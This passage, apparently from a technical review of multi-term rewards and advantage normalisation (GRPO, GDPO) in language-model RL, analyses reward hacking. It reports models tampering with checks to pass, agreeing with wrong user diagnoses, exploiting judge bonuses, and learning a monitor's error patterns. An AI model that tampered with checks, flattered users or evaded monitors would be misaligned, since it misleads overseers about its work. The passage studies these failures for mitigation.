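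At λ = 1, a shortcut that gets the monitor's top score earns the same reward as an honest failure, and a shortcut with a lower score earns more, so the quality of the monitor matters a great deal. When training continued at this weight, cheating fell to zero with Jiang and colleagues' monitor. It still made up 50.9% of passing solutions with another monitor, which reads the model's activity after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully.

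False alarms matter too, because they reduce the reward for honest work. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, make the comparison for Qwen3-4B on programming problems. Code that passed the tests earned 3, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flagged response lost 3. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a shortcut scored 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success scored 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. By the same arithmetic, the two score equally when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, honest attempts must succeed 60% of the time to match the shortcut.

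Wong and colleagues found that performance after training against these simulated monitors was in line with the comparison. Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy because their errors followed patterns that the policy could learn. As a result, the detection rate measured before training was too high to use in the calculation.

Their results also show why a designer can't simply choose a very large penalty. Penalties at half the value of the test reward failed to stop the shortcut. But when they doubled the penalty to 6 and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. A model can avoid the penalty without doing honest work by submitting something useless that the monitor ignores. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, a penalty of 6 lowers their average reward by 0.6, which is as much as the tests add at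 a 20% solve rate. Jiang and colleagues kept honest passes high even at λ = 10, which suggests that their monitor raised fewer or weaker false alarms.

A designer can also make the alternative better. Wong and colleagues replaced hard training problems, on which the model started at 20% accuracy, with easier ones on which it started at 49%. Without any monitor, the shortcut took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them. The shortcut still increased expected reward on any problem that the model sometimes failed, so the break-even point does not explain why it didn't take over in the other runs. However, the net gain in reward was smaller, and the model had more correct answers to learn from.

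### Partial credit and learned scores

Partial credit can create the same trade-off as a penalty. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, the model answered medical questions in which the user suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A response scored 1 if it matched a physician's answer, 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the user, and 0 otherwise. This is the Countdown-Code reward with p = 0.5.

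The model learned to agree with wrong suggestions. Wong and colleagues call this suboptimal because a correct answer always scores more. That is true for a model that knows the answers, but this one initially answered at most about a quarter of the training questions correctly. Always agreeing would score 1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, averaging 0.75. A policy that cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones would have to be right more than 75% of the time to score higher by giving its own answers.

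A learned score can replace an explicit penalty. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Countdown-Code puzzles alongside a discriminator, a second model that learned to distinguish Qwen's responses from a set of demonstrations. They multiplied the result of the check by the discriminator's estimate of how likely the response was to be a demonstration. Tampering fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles solved rose from about 20% to 60%.

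This worked even though 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering. An ideal discriminator's score for a kind of response is its frequency in the demonstrations divided by the sum of its frequencies in the demonstrations and in the policy's output. If half of the policy's responses tamper, a tampered response scores about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, while an untampered one scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The effective penalty grows as tampering becomes more common. Damani and colleagues saw tampering rise briefly around step 30 and then fall, and they offer a similar explanation.

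Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them worked less well on the puzzles. Suppose the discriminator gives tampered responses 0 and honest ones 0.5, and the policy solves a fraction q of the puzzles honestly. Under addition, tampering scores 1 for passing the check and an honest attempt averages q + 0.5, so tampering scores higher whenever the solve rate is below 50%. Under multiplication, tampering scores 0 and an honest attempt averages 0.5q, so the honest attempt scores higher whenever the policy has any chance of success.

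With a KL penalty in place of the discriminator, tampering stayed above 96% even at the largest coefficient tested, 0.01. The penalty was probably too small to offset the gain from tampering. Raising tampering from 1% to 96% of responses can add as little as about 4.3 to the divergence, which lowers the reward by about 0.04 at that coefficient. When the policy solves 20% of puzzles, unpenalised tampering raises the reward by 0.8.

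### Whether the policy ever finds the shortcut

Without a penalty, tampering increases the expected reward on every puzzle that the policy does not always solve. Yet when Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the unpenalised reward, only two learned to tamper, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

Tampering may have been too rare in those six for training to reinforce it. Wong and colleagues' coding runs scored 256 responses per step for 400 steps, or about 100,000 responses. A shortcut present in one response in a million would probably never appear in such a run.

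The starting policy can change this. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the check. O4-mini had sometimes tampered when it could not find an answer, so about 1.2% of the examples contained tampering. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never tampered. But once reinforcement learning began, tampering rose to between 80 and 90% of training responses in the two worst-affected models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation, both tampered in more than 96% of responses.

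Without those examples, tampering stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward was identical and no penalty applied, so this is strong evidence that the model needed the examples to find the shortcut. The examples also influenced which shortcut it learned. With them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always altered the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had learned to tamper without fine-tuning, altered the puzzle.

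In a further experiment on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share that contained tampering. Tampering took hold earlier with 10 or 20% than with 5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the tampering rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares, while in Qwen2.5-3B it levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45 to 52% with the others. Exposure doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever tampered even after fine-tuning on the original mixture. Khalifa and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences in its earlier training.

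The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a language model acting as a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It never did so for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task or for a special format in a medical one. Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare in those two settings for the policy to find.

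In the six successful settings, the feature took hold between steps 68 and 478. It generally took hold earlier when it was already associated with good responses. Self-praise, which was more common in responses that did the task badly, took more than 450 steps on both datasets.

How quickly a feature spreads after that seems to depend partly on how well the model can produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for three of them but only 66% for the special format. In the instruction-following task, that format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

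## How normalisation changes the weights

So far, the net payoff of a feature has used the weights the designer writes down. Training code usually normalises the rewards before the update, which can change those weights. If the code adds the terms and then normalises the total, the terms keep their relative weights within a prompt. If it normalises each term before adding, the relative weights change depending on how much each term varies.

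### Four procedures

For one prompt x, let μₖ(x) and σₖ(x) be the mean and standard deviation of term k across the group of rollouts.

GRPO adds first, then normalises the composite reward R by its group mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). Since R is a weighted sum, the advantage can also be written as

A = Σ wₖ (rₖ − μₖ(x)) / s(x)

where Σ means a sum over all the terms. Every term has the same divisor, so the exchange rate between terms k and j is still wₖ/wⱼ.

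Some recipes leave out the division, so that A = R − m(x). Liu and colleagues give two examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. This mean-only version gives each term its stated weight on every prompt.

Liu and colleagues' own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises first. It subtracts each term's group mean, divides by that term's own standard deviation, and only then applies the weights and adds:

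A = Σ wₖ (rₖ − μₖ(x)) / σₖ(x)

A final step rescales all the advantages in the training batch by a common factor, so that extra terms do not make the updates larger. This does not change the exchange rates between terms. Term k now has an effective weight of wₖ/σₖ(x). Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove that GDPO follows the gradient of an objective with these weights, if the standard deviations are treated as constants. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each term within the group, with equal weights and without the final step.

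The last option is to measure each term's standard deviation over the whole batch. Term k then has weight wₖ/σₖ, which is the same for every prompt in the batch. *SD-E²* (2026) does this and then applies GRPO's usual group normalisation to the weighted sum. Olaleye and colleagues also subtract the batch mean instead of the group mean, so rollouts for a hard prompt tend to get negative advantages whatever they contain. This adds noise, but on average it favours no feature.

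*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that a single setting in Hugging Face's TRL training library switches from adding the reward terms first to normalising them first, so the choice is easy to overlook.

### How the exchange rate moves

Suppose a reward adds a correctness term with weight 1.0 to a length term with weight 0.3. The correctness term scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the length term scores close to 1 for short answers and close to 0 for long ones. On a hard prompt, half the rollouts are correct, so the correctness score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rollouts are similar in length, so the length score has a standard deviation of only 0.06.

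Under GRPO, one unit of length score makes up for 0.3 units of correctness, as the designer intended. Under GDPO, the correctness weight becomes 1.0/0.5 = 2 and the length weight becomes 0.3/0.06 = 5, so one unit of length score makes up for 2.5 units of correctness.

This can lead training to reinforce a behaviour that the stated weights would discourage. Suppose the policy sometimes skips a final check, which raises the length score by 0.04 and lowers accuracy on the hard prompt by 8 percentage points. With the stated weights, skipping changes the total by 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.068. With GDPO's weights, the change is 5 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.08 = +0.04.

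Now suppose that half the prompts are like this one and the other half are so easy that every rollout is correct, with or without the check. Over the whole batch, correctness then has a standard deviation of about 0.43. Let the length score have one of 0.2, since different prompts need answers of different lengths. The table gives the difference in average advantage between rollouts that skip the check and rollouts that don't, before GDPO's final rescaling:

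| Procedure | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.14 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| Mean-only GRPO | −0.07 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| GDPO | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Each term normalised over the batch | −0.12 | +0.06 | −0.03 |

GRPO discourages skipping on the hard prompts, as the weights require, but strongly encourages it on the easy ones. Correctness does not vary on the easy prompts, so s(x) shrinks to 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018, and dividing by it makes a small gain large. If the policy can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, skipping spreads even though it lowers the average composite reward. GRPO's exchange rates therefore hold within each prompt but not between prompts.

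*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with standard-deviation scaling does not usually follow the gradient of the expected reward. A designer therefore can't make some prompts matter more by multiplying their rewards by a constant, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant.

### Weight per unit and weight per standard deviation

Some descriptions of these methods seem to contradict this account. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, GDPO makes each reward count in proportion to its weight, whereas adding the rewards before normalising them lets high-variance rewards dominate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) likewise shows that adding first rescales each weight by σₖ/s.

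Both are right if influence is measured per standard deviation of a term. For the hard prompt above, GRPO gives correctness an influence of 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 and length 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018, a ratio of about 28 to 1. GDPO keeps the stated ratio of 3.3 to 1 per standard deviation, while GRPO keeps it per unit of raw score.

Ichihara and colleagues illustrate the difference with two unrelated random rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. By their theorem, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of about 0.2 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. When each reward is normalised separately, both correlations are about 0.71.

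Which unit is better depends on whether the raw scores have a meaningful scale. If a designer has decided how many tokens a correct answer is worth, that decision is in raw units, and GDPO will discard it. But many scores have an arbitrary scale. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, using two signals from the model itself. One was the share of sampled answers that agreed, which runs from 0 to 1, and the other was a confidence measure whose size depends on the vocabulary. When they added the signals before normalising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. Equal raw weights had no useful meaning here, so normalising each signal was a sensible start.

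The per-standard-deviation reading is also useful to designers who adjust weights during a run. Girgis and colleagues raise a term's weight when the policy violates a limit and lower it when the policy complies. Under GRPO, raising one weight also changes s(x), and therefore the effect of every other term. The change in s(x) scales all terms within a group equally, but the amount of scaling differs between groups, which makes the effect of an adjustment harder to predict.

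### Constant terms and tiny differences

If every rollout in a group has the same score on a term, then rₖ − μₖ(x) is zero for all of them and the term drops out for that prompt, however large its weight. The effect on the remaining terms depends on the procedure.

In a group of four correct answers with length scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, length is the only term that varies. Its weight therefore cancels under GRPO, as the size of the tampering penalty did in the group with one tampered rollout. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.003. Under GDPO with a weight of 0.3, the shortest answer gets +0.42 before the final step, and a smaller weight would shrink this proportionally. Mean-only GRPO with a weight of 0.3 gives that answer +0.003.

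GDPO therefore limits a minor term better than GRPO on prompts where the main term is constant, but where the main term varies, GRPO may limit the minor term better, as it did with the skipped check.

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) describe a normalisation-amplification problem in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Their reward scored short correct answers slightly higher than long ones, and this division would have turned the small differences into updates as large as those for getting a problem right. They instead subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

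This effect can ruin a training run. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Agents received a reward of 10 for completing a task. At each step, they also gained or lost up to 0.1 depending on whether they predicted their next observation more accurately than they had predicted the previous one. These step rewards could add at most 0.1 over a whole episode, but early in training many groups contained only failures, and in those groups most of the variation in reward came from the prediction term. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

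Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction term, and final success was 0 or 1% with each. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of runs without the prediction term. This is strong evidence that the normalisation caused the collapse, and it shows why lowering the weight of a problematic term may have no effect under GRPO.

Other training recipes avoid such groups. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for accuracy and for generating many tokens at once. They found that when every sample was wrong, only speed affected the update, so they discarded prompts with no correct samples. Wang found that skipping all-failure groups helped only partly, and success was still about 10 points short.

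Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the random error in GRPO's updates has a lower bound, which rises as a prompt's reward variance shrinks. All else equal, if the standard deviation is ten times smaller, the bound on the squared error is a hundred times larger. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, describing it as an adaptive step size that takes larger steps on prompts where rewards vary little.

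How much GDPO changes the weights depends partly on the type of score. Olaleye and colleagues point out that with yes-or-no rewards and four rollouts, the standard deviation can only be 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero, so the changes are small. Larger groups allow larger changes. If 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format and 8 are correct, the standard deviations are about 0.24 for format and 0.5 for correctness, and format's weight relative to correctness roughly doubles. A format term can therefore gain weight as the policy gets close to always using the right format, then stop contributing once every rollout does.

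GDPO's final rescaling also has a side effect. When some groups in a batch contribute nothing because their rewards don't vary, it enlarges the advantages in the remaining groups. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out this effect for a single reward. If only a quarter of the groups contain any variation, the rescaling doubles the advantages in those groups.

### GDPO's tool-calling experiment

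Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with an example of two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 (using the standard deviation that divides by n − 1). They argue that a rollout that satisfies both rewards should get a stronger push than one that satisfies only one. GDPO gives ±0.71 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1.41 for 0 and 2. Mean-only GRPO also distinguishes the two cases, with ±0.5 and ±1.

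They then tested the methods on tool calling, where a model has to pick the right software functions and fill in their parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. The format term was 1 if the response had all the required parts in order and 0 otherwise. The correctness term ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference. These are averages over five runs on a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

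| Procedure | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Mean-only GRPO | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

On the 3B model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. GDPO also did better in most of the mathematics comparisons.

GDPO did better in these results, but they do not show why. The correctness term's range is six times as wide as the format term's, and Liu and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight. Normalising each term removes most of that difference, so GDPO probably gave format a much larger effective weight than GRPO did. A GRPO run with a higher format weight would show how much of the gain came from that larger weight. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain this way, since the mean-only runs reached 29% accuracy without ever getting the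 format right.

Exchange rates within a prompt don't explain the 0%, because they are the same in mean-only GRPO as in GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have helped GRPO. In groups where the rollouts are about equally correct, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes format differences count in full. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the differences in correctness on other prompts. If so, GRPO's models learned the format through the same magnification that ruined Wang's agents, which boosts minor terms whether or not the designer wants it to.

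### Are equal advantages lost information?

Liu and colleagues say that adding rewards before normalising them makes different combinations "collapse" into the same advantage, which they treat as lost information. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), for example, a model that gathers the patient's information well but recommends the wrong treatment can get the same total reward as one that gathers it badly but recommends the right treatment. GRPO then gives both the same advantage, and the paper cites this as a reason to expect a model trained with GDPO to learn both skills better.

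Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) make the argument geometrically in *BalCapRL*. With three reward terms, each rollout is a point in space, and all points with the same weighted sum lie on a plane (a hyperplane if there are more terms). They prove that GRPO gives every point on such a plane the same advantage when the other rollouts are held fixed.

The proof is correct, but it can also be read as showing that GRPO applies the weights as intended. If the weights set how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, two rollouts with the same weighted sum are equally good by the designer's own standard and should get the same advantage. Olaleye and colleagues accept this reading for designers whose weights refer to the raw rewards. If the tie between the two cancer plans seems wrong, the remedy is to give the treatment decision more weight.

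GDPO also produces ties. For given standard deviations, rollouts tie when they have the same sum of (wₖ/σₖ(x)) rₖ. These rollouts lie on a plane in reward space, at a different angle from GRPO's. (In a small group the surface curves slightly, because each rollout affects the mean and standard deviation.) GDPO separates rollouts that GRPO treats as equal, but how it separates them depends on how much each term varies in that group.

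Suppose correctness and format have equal weight. In a group of four rollouts, one is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is neither correct nor well formatted. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 each. GDPO gives the correct one +0.73 and the two well-formatted ones +0.42 each. The correct one gets more only because correctness was rarer than good format in this group. If two rollouts were instead correct but badly formatted and one was wrong but well formatted, GDPO would give the wrong one +0.73 and the correct ones +0.42 each.

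Liu and colleagues also count the distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces many more. This seems a weak argument for GDPO, because slightly unequal weights, such as 1 and 0.9, would break many of the same ties under GRPO. One of their examples is also mistaken if the weights are equal. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives zero advantages. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the normalised scores for the two rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel and GDPO also gives zero.

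Their other complaint is better founded. When GRPO divides by s(x), it discards information about how much better one rollout is than another, as the totals of 0 and 2 show. But the division causes that loss, not adding the terms first.

A designer can also avoid setting exchange rates between terms. *GPDPO* (2026) ranks one rollout above another only if the first is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. It leaves two rollouts unranked if each is better on a different term. When the experimenters ranked rollouts by a combined score instead, correctness fell. However, the method doesn't help the designer decide which trades between terms to accept, and that is often the decision they need to make.

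### Evidence from other tasks

If GDPO's benefit comes mainly from better weights, fixed weights on a sensible scale should do nearly as well. Ichihara and colleagues tested something close to this by training models to translate English, with one score for translation quality and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at translating into Japanese while its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. It sometimes scored well on readability by writing simple English instead of Japanese.

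The same thing happened with Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese. This share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with the mean-only version, which gives the scores the same relative weights. When Ichihara and colleagues normalised each score separately, the share fell from 14.7% to 5.6%.

Ichihara and colleagues then used a fixed mean and standard deviation for each score, calculated beforehand from earlier translation data. This amounts to choosing new weights once and keeping them. The model did not exploit the readability score, and it performed only slightly worse than when each score was normalised separately within each group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising by group, although they warn that fixed figures may not suit text from other domains. Repairing the readability score with a heavy penalty for outputs in the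 wrong language also helped. A language-model judge then preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for separate normalisation.

Ye and colleagues found a much larger difference in image captioning. They trained a 3B model with equally weighted rewards for accurate statements, for covering what a reference caption mentioned, and for good writing. On one benchmark of accuracy and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 when they normalised each reward separately, and 38.0 when they added the rewards before normalising. Adding first also made the captions shorter than they were before training. They attribute the failure to lost distinctions between rewards, but differences in the rewards' scales could also explain it, since a model can avoid inaccurate statements by saying less. They did not try fixed rescaling,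 so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Girgis and colleagues provide some evidence that weights are easier to use when each term is normalised separately. They trained a driving model with four reward terms, first at equal weights and then with 0.8 of the total weight on staying within the drivable area, where the model was weakest. This change raised the overall driving score from 0.445 to 0.463 when they added the terms before normalising, and from 0.490 to 0.623 when they normalised each term separately. Both final scores were below the 0.651 that the model had scored before reinforcement learning. The score exceeded 0.651 only when they adjusted the weights during training, reaching 0.743 when they added the terms first and 0.774 with separate normalisation.

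However, separate normalisation doesn't protect the most important term. Girgis and colleagues trained a 7B model on grade-school mathematics problems with terms for correctness, format, whole-number answers and brevity. With GDPO, the model answered 76.8% of the problems correctly in an average of 127 tokens. When they kept separate normalisation but raised the weight on correctness whenever accuracy fell below a target, it answered 88.7% correctly in an average of 257 tokens. A model of this size gets many such problems right in every rollout, so correctness would often have dropped out of the update under GDPO while brevity remained. This may explain the short answers.

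Verma had worse results with the search agent described earlier. None of four versions of GDPO beat the existing method, which added the terms and made the minor ones conditional on a correct answer. Verma concluded that, in the basic version, normalising five terms separately had diluted the influence of correctness. That fits the arithmetic, since normalisation can give a term that hardly varies as much influence as one that matters. But the runs were small, one ran out of memory, and three changed the reward as well as the normalisation, so they are weak evidence about GDPO in general.

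Few experiments compare normalising by group with normalising over the batch. Olaleye and colleagues compared them for tool calling with two rewards, and the batch version reached a slightly lower training reward than GDPO. They ran it only three times and regard the evidence as weak.

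## How correlation between reward terms changes the trade

Because a single feature can affect several reward terms, the scores on those terms are often correlated. The correlation between two terms is positive if most features that vary between rollouts raise both, and negative if most raise one and lower the other. Correlation changes how the average score on each term moves during training, and the score on a term can fall even when its weight is positive. It does not change any single feature's net effect on the weighted reward.

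The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this case, because the property it tracks can be a score as well as a yes-or-no feature. Under weak pressure, the average of any score changes by β times its covariance with the composite reward. Suppose the training code standardises each term, giving it a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and then adds the terms with their weights. Olaleye and colleagues show that the covariance of the sum with term k is

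wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between terms j and k, and Σ runs over all the other terms. This quantity is the pull on term k. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, it works out as follows:

| Correlation | Pull on the heavier term | Pull on the lighter term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.20 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the lighter term rises three times as fast as it would from its own weight alone, because most responses that score well on the heavier term also score well on the lighter one. The exchange rate between the terms stays the same, so a feature that raises only the lighter term by one standard deviation still adds 0.3 to the reward. At a correlation of −0.5, training lowers the lighter term, even though raising it would increase the reward.

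### When a rewarded term falls

For two terms with weights a and b, where a is larger, the pull on the lighter term is b + aρ. This is negative when

ρ < −b/a

With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the lighter term falls when the correlation ρ is below −0.3. The heavier term cannot fall, because its pull is 1.0 + 0.3ρ, which is at least 0.7. With more terms, mild conflicts add up. If the weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and the lightest term has a correlation of −0.25 with each of the others, its pull is 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.075, so it falls even though neither conflict alone would be enough.

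The condition holds to first order, meaning for a small step from the current policy. Correlations change as the policy changes, so a term that falls early may recover later, and one that rises early may later fall. The composite reward rises throughout. At a correlation of −0.5, it gains 0.85 from the heavier term and loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from the lighter one. A falling term is not an error if the weights express the trade the designer wants, but it does show that a positive weight does not guarantee improvement.

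When the code adds raw scores, as GRPO does, each weight in the condition must be multiplied by its term's standard deviation. In the earlier hard-prompt example, correctness had a weight of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while length had a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is then −(0.3 × 0.06)/(1.0 × 0.5), or about −0.04, so almost any negative correlation with correctness lowers the length score.

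Ichihara and colleagues observed falls of this kind. They trained two models to follow instructions, using a learned reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a length score that favoured answers close in length to a reference. Under GRPO, the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 in one model and to 0.37 in the other, while the reward model's score rose. In translation into Japanese, the readability score of a model called Sarashina rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but its translation quality score fell from 0.66 to 0.62. These two scores were negatively correlated during training, and readability varied more.

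Normalising each term separately, with equal weights, stopped most of these falls. This fits the condition, because −b/a is then −1 and neither term can fall to first order. But the pull on each term is 1 + ρ, which is close to zero when the terms conflict strongly. In the instruction task, both scores stayed near their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both terms matter, though it also means that training barely improved either score.

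### Where the correlation comes from

Many correlations arise because the same feature of a response affects several reward terms. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on four kinds of task. They found that length could correlate with correctness in mathematics and code, and that a learned reward model's score could correlate with both length and a rubric score. For an agent that handles untrusted text, avoiding tools altogether protects against malicious instructions but leaves the user's task undone, so security and usefulness can conflict.

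Other correlations follow from how the designer defines the terms. Gating, which pays one term only when another has reached a set level, makes the two rise and fall together. Suppose a share c of rollouts are correct, and a share f are both correct and in the right format. If only correct answers can earn the format reward, the correlation between the two yes-or-no terms is

ρ = √( f(1 − c) / (c(1 − f)) )

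When only correct answers can receive the format reward, the format and correctness terms are strongly correlated if most correct answers are well formatted. For example, if 60% of answers are correct and 54% are both correct and well formatted, the correlation is 0.88. If every correct answer is well formatted, the correlation is 1, and the format term only adds its weight to that of the correctness term.

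The same formula applies to tests that depend on each other. For example, a program must run before it can pass its tests. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained a coding model with equal rewards for running and for passing. The share of programs that ran levelled off between 92% and 96%, while the share that passed rose from about 36% to 54%. Assuming 94% of programs ran, the formula gives a rise in the correlation between the two rewards from roughly 0.19 to 0.27, and the researchers observed an overall increase.

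Learned reward models can also correlate because they make the same mistakes. Olaleye and colleagues cite research on combining several reward models, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), as evidence that models trained on similar data share errors. If two reward models each have a weight of 0.5 and both overrate a confident tone by 0.2, the composite also overrates it by 0.2. If only one does, the composite overrates it by 0.1.

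A designer using GRPO or GDPO should measure these correlations within each prompt, as with the gaps that make up a net payoff. Brevity and correctness can correlate positively across a batch, because easy questions need few tokens, even when they correlate negatively within every prompt.

### How conflict enlarges GRPO's updates

Correlation also affects the size of GRPO's updates, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the composite reward. As Hu and colleagues point out, the square of that divisor is the sum of all the covariances between the weighted terms, including each term's covariance with itself. For two terms with weights a and b and standard deviations of 1,

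s² = a² + b² + 2abρ

With equal weights of 1, s is about 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 0.45 at −0.9. The same difference in composite reward therefore gives an advantage more than four times as large when the terms conflict. The exchange rates within the prompt stay the same.

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, give this as a reason to avoid GRPO with several rewards, since a divisor near zero turns noise into large advantages. A group of four rollouts, with equal weights on correctness and brevity, illustrates the problem:

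| Correctness | Brevity | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.41 | +0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.41 | −0.12 |

The two terms almost cancel, with a correlation of −0.99, but GRPO still gives full-sized advantages to the totals of 1.1 and 0.9. GDPO's advantages, shown before its final rescaling, stay small. GRPO's large update is at least in the direction the weights specify if the brevity score is exact, but a difference of 0.1 may be chance if a learned model produced that score.

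Hu and colleagues' alternative, CorrGRPO, keeps the numerator but divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations instead of the covariances. After training with CorrGRPO, their 7B model passed all the tests on 24.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO.

The reason for the gain is less clear. When only one term varies within a group, CorrGRPO divides by 1, so the advantage is the same as in mean-only GRPO. CorrGRPO therefore also avoids magnifying tiny reward differences, which can ruin GRPO runs. The paper's main comparisons leave out mean-only GRPO, which would separate this benefit from the benefit of using correlations. Applying the same divisor in GDPO's final step lowered the average over four coding benchmarks from 48.9% to 48.2%.

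### Dropping rollouts on which the terms disagree

*GD²PO* (2026) takes a more drastic approach and removes rollouts whose advantages on the separate terms point in different directions. It also gives less weight to prompts with few rollouts left. In the group above, every rollout is above average on one term and below average on the other, so a strict filter would discard all four.

Removing rollouts whose advantages on the two terms have opposite signs ensures that, to first order, neither term falls. But this filter also discards trades that would raise the weighted reward, such as a large gain in correctness for a slight loss in format. With bell-shaped scores, it removes about half of all rollouts when the correlation between the terms is zero, 30% when it is 0.6 and 67% when it is −0.5.

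*GPDPO* compares pairs of rollouts instead, and measures conflict by the share of rollouts that have both positive and negative advantages. This share fell faster with *GPDPO* than with GRPO, GDPO or *GD²PO*. In the last 50 of 200 steps, the mean correctness reward was 1.63 with *GPDPO*, 1.42 with GRPO and 1.40 with *GD²PO*, so *GD²PO*'s filtering did not improve correctness over GRPO. The conflict share can fall because the policy finds responses that satisfy both terms, but it can also fall because one term stops varying, since the measure treats an advantage of zero as neutral.

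### Removing the correlation before summing

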